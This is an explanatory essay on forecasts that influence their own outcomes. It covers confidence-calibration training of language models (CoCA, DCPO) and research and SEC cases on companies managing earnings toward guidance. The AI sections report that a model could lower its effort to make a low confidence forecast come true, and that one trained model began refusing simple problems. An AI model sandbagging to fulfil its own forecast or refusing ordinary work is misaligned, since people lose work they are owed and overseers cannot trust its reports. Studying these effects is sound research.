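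### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

A model that forecasts its own success at a task also does the task, so developers can't give the two jobs to different advisers, but they can separate them within the model's training. *Confidence Before Answering* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one method for this, called CoCA, and *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes another, called DCPO. Both methods apply the reward for accurate confidence only to the words that state the confidence, and the reward for success only to the words that work out and give the answer.

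In both methods, training makes a model more likely to produce the words in its better-than-average attempts at a problem. Suppose a model makes four attempts and only the first is right, so its success rate is 0.25. It states a confidence of 0.25 on the second attempt and 0.9 on the others. If a single reward gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared gap between the stated confidence and the success rate, the four attempts receive 0.58, 0, −0.42 and −0.42.

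The second attempt scores above the average of −0.07, so training makes all its words more likely, including its wrong answer. These accidents should largely cancel out over many problems, but they make training noisier. With separate rewards, the second attempt's confidence scores best of the four, so training makes that confidence more likely and the wrong answer less likely.

CoCA has the model state its confidence before it starts work, like the earlier of the two forecasts that Finlay and colleagues trained, and compares that confidence with the success rate over all attempts at the problem. DCPO has the model do so after answering. The target is then halfway between the success rate and the result of that attempt, and the penalty is the absolute difference from the target, not its square.

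Tan and colleagues point out that DCPO's penalty isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model gets 6 of 8 attempts right but can't tell which ones. The target is 0.875 for a right answer and 0.375 for a wrong one. The model minimizes the average gap by always stating 0.875, although its true chance of being right is 0.75. Squaring the gap would make 0.75 the best choice.

Both teams compared separate rewards with a single reward for the whole response. In the table, *calibration error* is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right.

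| Test | Accuracy, separate rewards | Accuracy, single reward | Calibration error, separate rewards | Calibration error, single reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCA, mathematics | 49.9% | 52.8% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| CoCA, programming | 77.5% | 77.4% | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| CoCA, factual questions | 29.0% | 29.2% | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| DCPO, mathematics | 60.8% | 57.3% | 0.13 | 0.26 |

Li and colleagues trained their model only on mathematics, where separate rewards did slightly worse on both measures. Most of the difference in accuracy comes from three questions in one 30-question contest, so it is weak evidence against separate rewards. They helped most clearly in programming, which the model hadn't trained on. Ma and colleagues, however, found a large benefit in mathematics. They also tested the combined reward that Damani and colleagues proposed, which gave 56.5 percent accuracy and a calibration error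 of 0.14. Separate rewards therefore seem to help calibration in some settings, but the two papers' results conflict on whether they improve accuracy. The models in the table were also small, with seven or eight billion parameters.

Ma and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect a benefit. Models tend to be more confident when they are right, so training an overconfident model to be right more often also raises its average confidence, even though calibration requires lowering it. But in their proof, they hold accuracy fixed when deriving how to improve calibration, which exaggerates the conflict. Suppose a model is right 60 percent of the time and states 90 percent confidence when right and 65 percent when wrong. Its average confidence is 80 percent, which is 20 points too high. If it becomes right 70 percent of the time, its average confidence rises to 82.5 percent, but that is only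 12.5 points too high.

### How influence can still get through

Neither method fully separates the forecaster from the task, because the same network produces both the confidence and the answer. Training changes the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so a change that makes the model more likely to state low confidence may also make it more likely to give up. Ma and colleagues argue that training the confidence doesn't "explicitly" affect the answers, but they assume the two train independently, which shared parameters don't guarantee.

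This kind of influence would be a side effect, because the words of the answer get no reward for making a low forecast come true, and the success reward discourages any loss of accuracy.

In CoCA, the forecast can also affect the outcome because the model reads its own stated confidence before it answers. Suppose it states 0.1, then puts less effort into the answer and fails. The failure lowers the success rate for the problem, which makes 0.1 a more accurate forecast. With 16 attempts, one extra failure lowers the rate by only about six percentage points, but the effect adds up if low forecasts regularly reduce the model's effort. The reward for confidence would then favour forecasts that change the outcome, as with the bank run, even though that reward is never applied to the words of the answer. DCPO avoids this by asking for the confidence after the answer.

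Neither paper measures how much the forecast still influences the outcome, but both report warning signs. Li and colleagues trained one model first for correct answers and then only for accurate confidence. In the second stage, its responses became much shorter and it began refusing to answer. On a simple vector problem, it stated a confidence of 0.003 and asked for more information. The paper doesn't specify whether the second stage applied the reward only to the confidence words. If it did, the refusals must have come from the shared parameters or from the low forecast itself. When Ma and colleagues trained confidence on responses that the current model hadn't produced, accuracy fell from 60.8 to 56.3 percent. They concluded that such training can interfere with reasoning the model has already learned.

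### Analysts, auditors and independent directors

Outside analysts forecast a company's profit but don't run the company, so they can't cut its research budget to make the forecast come true. They still influence the result, because managers treat the analysts' consensus forecast as a target. Suppose the consensus is $1.00 per share, the company is on track for $0.96, and managers close three-quarters of the gap. The company reports $0.99, and the analysts appear to have missed by one cent, although they overestimated the underlying business by four. Managers also influence the analysts' forecasts by issuing guidance.

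Auditors, the outside accountants who check a company's accounts, can stop managers from using an unreasonable estimate of unpaid invoices to meet a forecast, much as a good grader stops a model from getting credit for a wrong answer. But auditors have little control over ordinary business decisions, and the company pays them, so this separation is incomplete as well.

Independent directors sit on a company's board but don't work for its management. They can help decide what managers earn, so they could reward the finance staff for accurate forecasts and the division heads for profit. This would resemble the separate rewards in CoCA and DCPO and have a similar weakness. Both groups usually answer to the same chief executive, who can press the finance staff for a convenient forecast or the divisions for a convenient result. The directors also get much of their information from the managers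 they are supposed to oversee.

### What an outsider doesn't know

Separating the forecaster from the outcome can make forecasts less accurate, because the people doing the work often know most about how it will turn out. Suppose a finance chief's forecasts typically miss by one cent a share by chance, and an outside analyst's by five. If the finance chief also shades every forecast by *b* cents, the average squared error is 1 + *b*² for the finance chief and 25 for the analyst. The finance chief's forecast is more accurate unless the shading exceeds about 4.9 cents. But this comparison leaves out what managers might do to hit their own number. If they discount goods, as in the earlier example that cost shareholders $4 million, the harm may outweigh the extra accuracy.

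Li and colleagues compared three forecasters in a study that bears on the same choice in AI. The first was a separate small model that saw only the question. The second was a *probe*, a small network that reads the answering model's internal activity but can't change it. The third was CoCA, in which the answering model forecasts its own success. The table shows how often each forecaster gave a right answer a higher probability than a wrong one. Guessing would give 50 percent.

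| Forecaster | Mathematics | Programming | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model | 83% | 55% | 61% |
| Probe | 84% | 62% | 64% |
| The model itself (CoCA) | 71% | 72% | 69% |

All three had trained only on mathematics, and the two separate forecasters did better than the model's own forecasts in that subject but worse in the others. With two smaller answering models, the model's own forecasts were best in all three subjects. Access to the model's internals can't be the whole explanation, because the probe had it too and still did poorly on programming. CoCA also trained its forecasts while the model was still learning, whereas the probe learned from a finished model. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) likewise found that a separate predictor attached to a model was reasonably well calibrated, but less accurate than one trained as part of the model.

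*Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) tries to keep both advantages. A small companion model learns from the main model's attempts during training, and forecasts success by reading the main model's internal activity. The main model isn't rewarded for the accuracy of those forecasts, so it has no incentive to make them come true. But only people with access to that activity can use the companion, and it doesn't directly improve the main model's stated confidence in its own answers.

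## Do companies adjust their accounts to match their own forecasts?

In 1999 Ron Kasznik studied whether managers who publish an annual forecast then adjust the company's accounts to match it. He thought they had reason to, because investors might sue over a wrong forecast and managers might lose their reputation for accuracy. He predicted that they would use accounting choices to raise profit when it was heading below the forecast and lower it when it was heading above.

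Kasznik also expected larger adjustments where a forecast error would hurt managers more, and thought that forecasting too high probably hurt them more than forecasting too low. In the earlier calculation, an agent closed a share *w*/(*w* + *c*) of its gap, where *w* was the penalty for missing the forecast and *c* the penalty for adjusting. Suppose *c* is 1, and *w* is 3 for a shortfall but only 1 for a surplus. A company that forecast $1.00 would then report $0.99 if it was heading for $0.96, and $1.02 if it was heading for $1.04.

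The results supported the first half of Kasznik's prediction. Call, Chen and colleagues (2013) report in *Short-term earnings guidance and accrual-based earnings management* that he found positive abnormal accruals in companies that reported earnings below their own annual forecasts. They mention no corresponding result for companies that finished above their forecasts, so downward adjustment is best treated as only a prediction.

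These companies missed their forecasts even though accruals raised their earnings, as with the company that went from $0.96 to $0.99. A company that closed its whole gap would report exactly $1.00 and wouldn't be in this group, so the result provides little evidence about the managers who adjusted most successfully.

### How an honest company can show the same pattern

A company can miss its forecast and show positive abnormal accruals without adjusting its accounts. Suppose it spends $12 million making goods that it plans to sell for $20 million in cash in December, but no one buys them. Profit is $8 million below plan and cash is $20 million below plan, so accruals are $12 million higher than planned. The Jones model increases the discrepancy because it predicts lower accruals when sales are weak. Researchers also use the Kasznik version of the model, which accounts for operating cash flow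 and should remove part of this effect.

Honest optimism can also produce this pattern. Call and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Gong, Li and Xie, who found that companies with high accruals in one year tended to forecast too much profit for the next. Gong and colleagues assumed that the same errors of judgment affected both the accruals and the forecast. A finance chief who overestimates the financial health of the company's customers will set aside too little for unpaid invoices and forecast too many sales. When sales fall short, the company misses its forecast and has positive abnormal accruals, even though nobody was trying to reach a target.

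### Quarterly forecasters and similar companies

Call and colleagues asked whether companies that forecast their earnings adjust their accounts more than similar companies that don't. They used data from 2001 to early 2011 and left out utilities and financial companies. They counted a company as a guider in any quarter for which it published an earnings forecast during the 90 days before the quarter ended.

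They first estimated how likely each company was to give guidance, based on characteristics such as its size, profitability, how many analysts followed it and how predictable its earnings were. They then matched each company that gave guidance with one that gave none in the same quarter but had been almost equally likely to give it, which produced 16,888 pairs.

They compared the pairs on two measures. The first was the size of abnormal accruals, ignoring the sign, so raising profit by $4 million counted the same as lowering it by $4 million. The second was *discretionary revenues*, the change in customers' unpaid invoices that the change in sales doesn't explain. If unpaid invoices grow much faster than sales, the company may be recording sales too early. The table gives the averages as a percentage of each company's assets.

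| Companies | Abnormal accruals | Discretionary revenues |
|---|---|---|
| Matched companies without guidance | 2.64% | 1.54% |
| All guiders | 2.53% | 1.44% |
| Guided in 1 of the last 4 quarters | 2.93% | 1.76% |
| Guided in 2 of the last 4 | 2.81% | 1.55% |
| Guided in 3 of the last 4 | 2.53% | 1.50% |
| Guided in all 4 | 2.35% | 1.31% |

On average, guiders had abnormal accruals about 4 percent smaller than the matched companies, and discretionary revenues about 6 percent smaller. For companies that guided every quarter, the differences were about 11 and 14 percent, respectively. At the example company, with $2 billion of assets, the 4 percent difference would be about $2.3 million a quarter, or two cents a share. Guiders' averages were still smaller after the researchers controlled for debt, growth, volatility and other characteristics.

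Companies that guided in only one or two of the last four quarters had *larger* averages than the companies without guidance. The comparison isn't fair, because the researchers chose the companies without guidance to resemble guiders as a whole. But the result means the overall difference comes from companies that guide in most quarters. Regular forecasting may discipline managers, as Dutta and Gigler's model suggests, or companies with steady businesses may find it easier to keep forecasting.

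Some critics worry that managers talk up expectations and then inflate profit to meet them. Call and colleagues therefore looked at upward and downward adjustments separately, and found that companies that issued forecasts had smaller abnormal accruals in both directions. Their upward adjustments were smaller whether they had guided analysts up or down.

The study also covered companies that needed to raise money, since managers have a particular reason to inflate profit before selling shares. Among companies without guidance, those that increased their number of shares by at least 20 percent had yearly abnormal accruals 2.57 percentage points higher than those that didn't. Among companies with guidance, the difference was 0.87 points. Guidance was not associated with a smaller difference in discretionary revenues.

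### Whether guidance caused the difference

Matching makes companies alike only in ways that researchers measure, so an unmeasured factor could explain both the guidance and the cleaner accounts. For example, a new finance chief might like to forecast and be careful with the accounts. Companies with clean accounts might also be more willing to publish forecasts. To check for this, Call and colleagues controlled for each company's abnormal accruals in the previous quarter. Guiders still had smaller abnormal accruals, by 0.13 percent of assets. But companies with larger abnormal accruals in one quarter were slightly less likely to give guidance in the next, so the accounts and the guidance may affect each other.

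The researchers then compared the same companies before and after they started or stopped giving quarterly guidance. Fifty-seven companies gave no guidance for at least two years and then gave it for at least two years. After they started, their average abnormal accruals fell from 2.97 to 2.30 percent of assets, while the average rose at companies that stopped. Discretionary revenues barely changed in either group.

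The fall of 0.67 points is about six times the difference between guiders and their matches, so guidance probably wasn't the only cause. Companies may start forecasting when their business becomes more predictable, which would also shrink their abnormal accruals. Call and colleagues left out the quarter in which guidance began and the one before it to limit the effect of any upheaval at the time, but this wouldn't remove the effect of a lasting change in the business.

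They point out that their results are averages, and that some forecasters may behave much worse. The companies they studied also chose to forecast, so the results can't show what would happen if a regulator required it. The study covers only accounting adjustments. A company with small abnormal accruals may have cut its research budget instead, and executives told Graham and colleagues they would rather do that than adjust their accounts.

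Call and colleagues also found no difference in abnormal accruals or discretionary revenues between companies that gave only annual forecasts and similar companies that gave none. The evidence that forecasting restrains managers therefore applies only to quarterly guidance. But a 2011 study by Acito, which Call and colleagues summarize, found that companies managed their earnings to a similar extent whether or not they gave quarterly guidance.

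### How both findings can be right

Kasznik's findings and those of Call and colleagues can both be right, because they measured different things. Kasznik looked at which way managers adjusted the accounts when the company was missing its forecast. Call and colleagues looked at how much companies that forecast adjusted their accounts overall, compared with similar companies. Managers who forecast could adjust heavily when they are about to miss and still adjust less on average, if forecasting makes those situations less common.

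Suppose 100 companies give guidance and 100 don't. The second group aims for the analysts' consensus, which is less accurate because the analysts had no guidance from the company.

| | Companies with guidance | Companies without guidance |
|---|---|---|
| On course to hit the target | 80 | 40 |
| Heading for four cents below | 10 | 30 |
| Heading for four cents above | 10 | 30 |
| Share of each gap closed | three-quarters | half |
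| Average adjustment across all 100 | 0.6 cents | 1.2 cents |

When a company that issues guidance is about to miss its target, it raises its reported profit by three cents, compared with two cents at a company without guidance. But only 20 of the 100 companies with guidance are about to miss, so their average adjustment is half that of the companies without guidance.

Call and colleagues have some evidence that guidance makes large gaps between analysts' forecasts and actual earnings less common. Companies that issued guidance were more likely than others to hit the analysts' consensus exactly, or to beat or miss it by one or two cents. If they were mainly adjusting their accounts to reach the consensus, they should have had fewer narrow misses than other companies. It seems more likely that guidance helped analysts forecast accurately.

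The same reasoning may explain why annual forecasts made no difference. A company that forecasts in January has most of the year ahead of it, so its result has more time to drift from the forecast. If 40 of the 100 guiders in the example, instead of 20, had a gap of four cents, the guiders' average adjustment would be 1.2 cents, the same as for companies without guidance.

The two studies also cover different periods. Kasznik's companies made their forecasts before the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, while most of Call and colleagues' data come from afterwards. Some of the managers in the later study whose accounts showed no sign of adjustment may have been lowering their forecasts instead, which would fit the shift that Koh and colleagues found.

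### How much accrual measures can show

In Call and colleagues' sample, the average abnormal accrual in a single quarter was 2.6 percent of assets, while the average profit was 1 percent of assets. At the example company, 2.6 percent of assets would be $52 million, about twice what it earns in a quarter. Managers at an ordinary company are unlikely to invent or hide that much profit, so most of the measure must reflect normal business and errors in the model.

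*Distinguishing accruals-based from real-based earnings management* (Gerakos, Rabe and Resutek, 2025) summarizes a broader version of this criticism, which the accounting researcher Ray Ball made in 2013. Ball thought the belief that earnings management is widespread was among the "most incorrect" in the accounting literature. He argued that the amounts involved were implausibly large, and that academics using public data claimed to detect distortions that auditors, with far better information, had apparently missed.

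Abnormal accruals tend to be larger at companies with volatile cash flows, even if nobody manages the accounts, so errors in the measure may differ between forecasters and non-forecasters. In Call and colleagues' main analysis, a typical difference in volatility between companies went with a difference in abnormal accruals of about 0.47 percent of assets, nearly four times the difference they found between forecasters and their matches. They controlled for volatility, but if they measured it imperfectly, part of the apparent effect of forecasting could come from forecasters having steadier businesses.

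Growth causes a similar problem, because growing companies normally have higher accruals. In *The effects of firm growth*, Collins, Pungaliya and Vijh note that researchers who use quarterly data usually measure growth by comparing sales with the previous quarter. For a toy company, that comparison mostly reflects Christmas sales. They found that measuring sales growth over four quarters produced far fewer false signs of managed accounts. Call and colleagues used the quarterly change in sales in their accruals model, although their matched companies were growing at similar rates.

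Another error can make honest companies appear to be adjusting their profit toward their forecasts. Researchers can estimate what a company would have earned without adjustments by subtracting its estimated abnormal accruals from its reported profit. Suppose an honest company forecasts $1.00 and earns $1.00. If the estimate of its abnormal accruals is four cents too high, the company seems to have earned $0.96 before adjustments and raised its profit to meet the forecast. If the estimate is four cents too low, it seems to have earned $1.04 and hidden the surplus. A whole sample of honest companies could therefore appear to be adjusting profit up or down to match their forecasts. Sorting companies by reported earnings, as in the result that Call and colleagues attribute to Kasznik, avoids this error but leaves out companies that adjusted their profit enough to meet their forecasts.

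### Tracing an adjustment into the next year

Gerakos and colleagues look at what happens to profit afterwards, rather than estimating abnormal accruals for each company. When an accounting adjustment reverses the next year, profit falls but cash doesn't change. If managers cut advertising instead, the company loses sales the next year, so both profit and cash fall.

One of their examples is a company that normally earns $40 a year and has a bad year in which it would earn only $30. If its accountants adjust an estimate, it reports $40 that year and $30 the next, so the $10 shortfall shows up a year late. If managers cut spending by $10 instead, it reports $40 and then $25. It earns $5 less over the two years than it would have with the accounting adjustment, because the spending cut loses sales worth more than the $10 saved.

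Gerakos and colleagues tested this on annual results from 1973 to 2022. They compared suspect companies, whose profit rose slightly although their sales didn't grow, with companies whose profit also rose slightly but whose sales were growing. For each extra dollar a company earned in one year, the change in its profit the next year was about 14 cents lower among the suspects. About eight of those cents came from cash and six from accruals, which suggests that managers had changed both their accounts and their business decisions.

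Gerakos and colleagues also examined fourth-quarter results, comparing suspects that had matched the analysts' consensus or beaten it by a cent with companies that had missed it by one or two cents. The suspects' profits were again less persistent, by about nine cents per dollar, but this time only accruals could explain the difference. They think managers have too little time in the last weeks of a quarter to change much in the business. If they are right, Call and colleagues' focus on accruals is a smaller weakness for quarterly guidance than it would be for annual forecasts.

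The annual estimates are rough. The paper's figures for the share of adjustments made through accruals range from 30 to 65 percent, so they support a mixture of methods but no particular split. Companies with flat or falling sales may also have less durable profits for reasons unrelated to adjusting their accounts. The model fits the quarterly data best if suspects raised their profit by an average of 1 percent of assets. That would be $20 million at the example company, five times the four-cent gap it was trying to close.

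These tests cover small profit increases and analysts' forecasts, so they can't show whether managers aim for their own company's guidance. Researchers could test that the same way, by checking whether companies that just reach their own forecasts have less durable profits than companies that just miss them.

### Forecasts that change by accident

Forecasts and profits often move together because both depend on how the business is doing. To show that a forecast affects profit, a researcher needs forecasts that change for a reason unrelated to the business. In *Living up to Analyst Expectations*, Shore (2023) found such a reason in mergers between brokerages. Merging brokerages often have two analysts covering the same company and let one go.

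Suppose five analysts follow a company. Four forecast earnings of $1.00 a share and the fifth forecasts $1.10, so the consensus is $1.02. If the fifth analyst loses their job because their employer merges with another firm, the consensus falls to $1.00, although nothing has changed at the company they followed.

Shore identified 27 brokerage mergers between 1990 and 2020 and used each analyst's forecasts for all the companies they covered to estimate how optimistic that analyst was. About 1,100 companies in the data lost an analyst through a merger. The analysts who left were about as optimistic and as accurate as those who stayed, which makes it less likely that brokerages were choosing whom to remove based on either trait.

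Reported earnings followed the consensus about one for one. In the example, the company would report about two cents less after the optimist left. The estimate was 1.04, but the margin of error allows for anything from about 0.5 to 1.6, so earnings may have moved only half as much as the consensus. Earnings responded to higher and lower forecasts alike, which fits a steady incentive to report close to the forecast better than a bonus that jumps when the company reaches it.

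Accruals seemed to account for the whole response, but the evidence for this is weaker. The estimated effect on accruals was only marginally significant. The estimated effect on cash flow was close to zero, but so imprecise that the true effect could have been as large as the effect on total earnings.

Shore also added analysts' forecasts to a version of Stein's model, in which managers inflate profit to raise the share price. In this version, forecasts give investors more information about the company, which gives managers more reason to inflate profit. When Shore fitted the model to real data and then removed the forecasts, average earnings rose by 0.62 standard deviations. This is the opposite of what we would expect from Dutta and Gigler's model, but in that model the manager makes the forecast, and shareholders can base the manager's pay on it.

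The forecasts in Shore's study were also made by other people. A company's own forecast might influence its managers more, because more of their reputation is at stake, or less, because they can choose a number they expect to reach. Companies that don't issue guidance still have the analysts' consensus to meet, so Call and colleagues were probably comparing companies with two targets to companies with one.

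### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be companies' internal projections from just before they close their accounts. If researchers knew that a company had forecast $1.00, was on track to earn $0.96 and reported $0.99, they would not need to estimate its abnormal accruals. Auditors' records could show which accounting estimates changed in those last weeks. The next year's results would help show whether the new estimates were reasonable or had raised one year's profit by reducing the next year's.

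Companies whose guidance differs from the analyst consensus would show which of the two targets matters more to managers. Suppose many companies have forecast earnings of $1.00 a share while analysts expect $1.02. If unusually many of them report exactly $1.00, even though their internal projections were more spread out, managers are probably aiming for their own forecast.

Neither test would show whether forecasting leads to more or less adjustment overall. To test that, some companies would have to start forecasting for reasons unrelated to their business. For example, a regulator could require it of a random half of the companies that have never forecast. If Kasznik's finding and Call and colleagues' finding are both effects of forecasting, these companies should adjust their accounts more when they are about to miss a forecast but less on average. If their average adjustments grew, the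 critics would be right about the accounts. If nothing changed, the differences Call and colleagues found probably came from the kind of company that chooses to forecast. However, managers who have to publish a forecast may also care less about meeting it than managers who volunteer one.

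## Do companies change how they operate to match their own forecasts?

In mid-January 2015, with two weeks left in the quarter, the chip maker Marvell was about $50 million short of its revenue forecast. Its senior managers told the sales staff to persuade customers to take early delivery of goods they had ordered for later quarters. Marvell did this for three quarters in a row, according to *In the Matter of Marvell Technology Group, Ltd* (2019), the order that settled a case brought by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Marvell neither admitted nor denied the findings.

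### Sales that Marvell pulled forward

Marvell's main target was a revenue forecast, not a profit forecast. Its finance staff tracked what they called "organic" or "natural" revenue, which excluded the sales pulled forward. Investigators could therefore compare the revenue Marvell reported with what it would have been without those sales, a comparison researchers normally can't make.

| Quarter ended | Revenue guidance | Sales pulled forward | Share of the quarter's revenue |
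|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2015 | $880–900 million | $24 million | 3% |
| 2 May 2015 | $810–830 million, later cut to $710–740 million | $64 million | 9% |
| 1 August 2015 | $710–740 million | $77 million | 11% |

In the first of these quarters, Marvell still missed its revenue guidance, reporting $857 million. It beat its earnings guidance by one cent a share and called the results "overall on target".

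In the second quarter, Marvell changed both its forecast and its result. By mid-April, its finance staff expected revenue of only $641–669 million. On 24 April, eight days before the quarter ended, Marvell lowered its guidance to $710–740 million, although internal documents showed that it would need about $50 million of early sales to reach even that. It then reported $724 million and announced that it had met its guidance.

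The amounts had to grow because each early sale reduced a later quarter's sales. If every early sale came from the next quarter, $24 million of the $64 million that Marvell pulled into the second quarter only replaced sales it had already taken from that quarter, so the net gain was $40 million. In the third quarter, it pulled in $77 million but would have had $64 million to replace, for a net gain of just $13 million. Demand was also falling, so new orders weren't replacing the sales it had already taken. Sales managers warned about this from the start, but one employee wrote during the third quarter that "we will worry about next QTR later".

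Marvell offered customers rebates, discounts, free products and more time to pay. One customer accepted a multimillion-dollar shipment early in return for $75,000 of free parts. If the order was worth $3 million, that was a 2.5 percent discount, far below the 20 percent in the earlier example of January's goods. The SEC didn't estimate the incentives' total cost, so the case is better evidence that managers moved sales to meet guidance than that they gave up much value.

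The SEC's case rested on Marvell hiding the early sales from investors, who believed the company had met its guidance through normal demand and didn't know that later quarters would suffer. Senior managers didn't tell the board or the outside auditor either, and on at least two occasions references to the early sales were removed from drafts of documents meant for the board. In April 2015 an employee who worked on the company's disclosures warned that Marvell might have to tell investors about the sales. Managers falsely replied that the sales weren't mainly for reaching guidance, and had the employee send an email saying there was no problem. The board found out in August, and Marvell later paid a $5.5 million penalty.

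Internal sales targets were involved as well as public guidance. In late 2014 senior managers had stopped basing those targets on the sales teams' own forecasts and imposed higher ones, much as in the budgets Jensen described. The SEC found that the plan began in response to these internal targets, and that a main motive was the fear that missing public guidance would hurt the share price.

One case can't show how common the practice is. *SEC Cracks Down on Earnings Management* (2019), a note from the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, described it as anecdotally "not a terribly uncommon practice" and mentioned a similar SEC action involving the sportswear company Under Armour.

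### Profit that Archer-Daniels-Midland moved between divisions

Archer-Daniels-Midland (ADM), one of the world's largest food processors, also moved a result toward its own forecast, but by changing its accounts rather than its operations. From January 2020 to July 2022, ADM repeatedly told investors that its Nutrition division, which makes ingredients for food and animal feed, would increase operating profit by 15 to 20 percent a year. Nutrition bought raw materials from ADM's two other divisions, and ADM said it recorded these sales at roughly market prices. The SEC's *In the Matter of Archer-Daniels-Midland Company, Vince Macciocchi, and Ray Young* (2026) describes how executives changed those prices when Nutrition was at risk of missing the forecast.

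The clearest example is from 2021. Late in 2020, the price of one raw material rose unexpectedly, and some ADM executives suggested lowering the growth forecast for the Nutrition division. Instead, another division gave Nutrition a rebate, which came to $20.7 million over the year. In July 2021, ADM raised Nutrition's growth goal for the year from 15 to 20 percent, and it later reported growth of 20 percent. Without the rebate, Nutrition would have grown 17 percent.

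In 2022 ADM moved another $9.1 million to Nutrition, partly by applying new prices to sales that the divisions had already made. That raised reported growth from 5 to 7 percent, still far below the forecast. This suggests that executives cared about how far they missed the target, as well as whether they missed it. But they may have started looking for adjustments when the target still seemed within reach.

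These changes didn't involve moving goods or cancelling projects. ADM confirmed that they didn't affect its overall earnings, according to Bloomberg Law's *ADM Rises After Revising Years of Internal Unit Sales* (2024). Researchers who calculate abnormal accruals or abnormal spending from a whole company's accounts would therefore have found nothing unusual.

ADM's executives also treated additional profit as less valuable once the company had passed a target. By October 2022, ADM had already surpassed its overall guidance for the fourth quarter. One executive passed on the message that "nobody cares anymore about Q4" as a whole, but that investors would be watching Nutrition. The other divisions could give up profit without causing ADM to miss a target.

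The effect of the forecast can't be separated from the effect of pay, because ADM's bonus and share plans for 2020 and 2021 counted Nutrition's growth, even for managers in the divisions that gave up profit. ADM paid a $40 million penalty, and the company and two former executives settled without admitting or denying the findings. Feed Strategy's *ADM agrees to pay $40 million to settle accounting fraud case* reported that the SEC also filed a complaint against a third former executive. The SEC's claims in that complaint are allegations.

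### Research spending at companies that guide often

Marvell and ADM came to the SEC's attention because something had gone wrong. To test whether forecasting is associated with changed behaviour at ordinary companies, researchers have mostly looked at research spending. Many executives told Graham and colleagues that they would cut this spending to meet a target.

In *Earnings Guidance and Managerial Myopia*, Cheng, Subramanyam and Zhang (2005) studied 989 American companies over the 12 quarters from 2001 to 2003. Within each industry, they compared the third of companies that published earnings guidance most often with the third that published it least often. The frequent guiders gave guidance for 9.7 quarters on average, and the occasional guiders, some of which never gave any, for 1.1.

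| | Frequent guiders | Occasional guiders |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly research spending, as a share of assets | 4.8% | 6.3% |
| Results that met or beat analysts' forecasts from the start of the quarter | 50% | 53% |
| Results that met or beat analysts' final forecasts | 86% | 75% |
| Average change in return on assets, 2000 to 2003 | −2.7 points | +7.8 points |
| Median change in return on assets, 2000 to 2003 | −2.4 points | −0.5 points |

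After the researchers controlled for industry, size, growth prospects and other characteristics, the gap in research spending shrank from 1.5 to 0.68 percent of assets. That is still about a tenth of what the occasional guiders spent. For the example company with $2 billion of assets, the gap would be $13.6 million a year.

Selection could explain some of this. The largest gap was in healthcare, where frequent guiders spent 9 percent of their assets on research and occasional guiders 24 percent. A young drug company with nothing to sell spends most of its money on research and has no profit to forecast. Controls for sales and growth prospects may not fully remove such differences.

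A more direct test looked at quarters in which a company's earnings fell short of what analysts had forecast at the start of the quarter. Frequent guiders had cut research spending from the previous quarter in 49.8 percent of these cases, and occasional guiders in 44.3 percent. There was no clear difference in other quarters. Critics would expect this pattern, but a gap of 5.5 percentage points is modest. The test may also miss the most successful cuts, because a company that cut enough research to lift its earnings above the original forecast would count among those that had never been behind.

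The evidence on later growth is weaker. Among occasional guiders, the average return on assets rose strongly but the median fell slightly, so a minority of companies with very large gains must account for much of the difference. Cheng and colleagues also measured growth over nearly the same years as research spending, although research usually takes longer to pay off. Companies with poor prospects may have reduced their research for good reasons and published guidance to warn investors. The researchers acknowledged that they couldn't rule this out, and that managers who already favour short-term results may be more likely to give guidance. They did not claim that guidance caused the lower spending.

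In a later version of the paper under the same title, Cheng and Subramanyam (2010) reported that the gap in research spending remained after they allowed for the possibility that guidance and research influence each other. They also found that frequent guiders reached analysts' forecasts both by talking the forecasts down and by cutting research. Marvell did the same with revenue in spring 2015.

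Both versions, though, compared companies' earnings with the analysts' consensus. The studies show how companies that publish forecasts behave, but not whether they try to meet their own forecasts.

### Guidance that companies give after losing an analyst

García Osma, Guillamón Saorín and Mercado (2022), in *Quarterly earnings guidance and real earnings management*, looked for companies that gave guidance for some reason other than wanting to hit a target. Like Shore, they used changes in brokerage staffing. Some companies lose an analyst only because the brokerage's own business is doing badly and it cuts staff. Their managers may then publish a forecast to keep investors informed and interested.

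The researchers predicted these losses instead of counting actual ones, because a brokerage may drop the companies with the worst prospects. If a brokerage shrinks from 20 analysts to 15, every company it covers counts as losing one-fourth of an analyst. They then marked the quarters in which a company's predicted coverage fell by more than 15 percent, which is about one analyst at the average company.

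They measured real earnings management by adding two of Roychowdhury's measures, unusually high production costs and unusually low discretionary spending. Their main sample was 56,295 company quarters from 2003 to 2017 in which managers appeared, by this combined measure, to have raised profit. The table shows how much the combined measure differed, as a percentage of assets, from its level at companies with neither guidance nor a loss of coverage.

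| | No loss of coverage | Loss of coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0 | +0.26 |
| Guidance | +0.03 | −0.25 |

Companies that lost coverage and stayed silent showed slightly more real earnings management, while those that lost coverage and published a forecast showed less. The difference is about 0.5 percent of assets, which would be $10 million a quarter at the example company. In ordinary quarters, guidance made no detectable difference. These results support Ajinkya and Gift's theory that managers who correct investors' expectations have less need to change how they run the business to meet them.

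This evidence is weakened by the fact that companies choose whether to publish a forecast after losing an analyst, even though they don't choose the loss itself. Managers who expect a comfortable quarter may be more willing to publish than managers who are already struggling, and they would have less reason to cut spending whether or not they published.

Losing coverage also didn't make companies much more likely to give guidance. They gave it in 25 percent of the quarters with a loss of coverage and in 22 percent of the others, so most of those that forecast after a loss of coverage would probably have done so anyway. García Osma and colleagues tested this by leaving out companies that had lost coverage but had already given guidance in each of the previous two quarters, and the result was almost as strong. They also found that forecasts issued after a loss of coverage were more accurate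 and more precise than other forecasts, which fits their view that managers issued them to inform investors. They concede that their design can't entirely remove the selection problem.

They write in their abstract that guidance "appears problematic" at companies that give it infrequently, that forecast good news or that face strong pressure over earnings. Their detailed results give this little support. Ordinary guidance was associated with somewhat more real earnings management in each of these groups, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. After a loss of coverage, guidance was associated with less real earnings management in all three groups.

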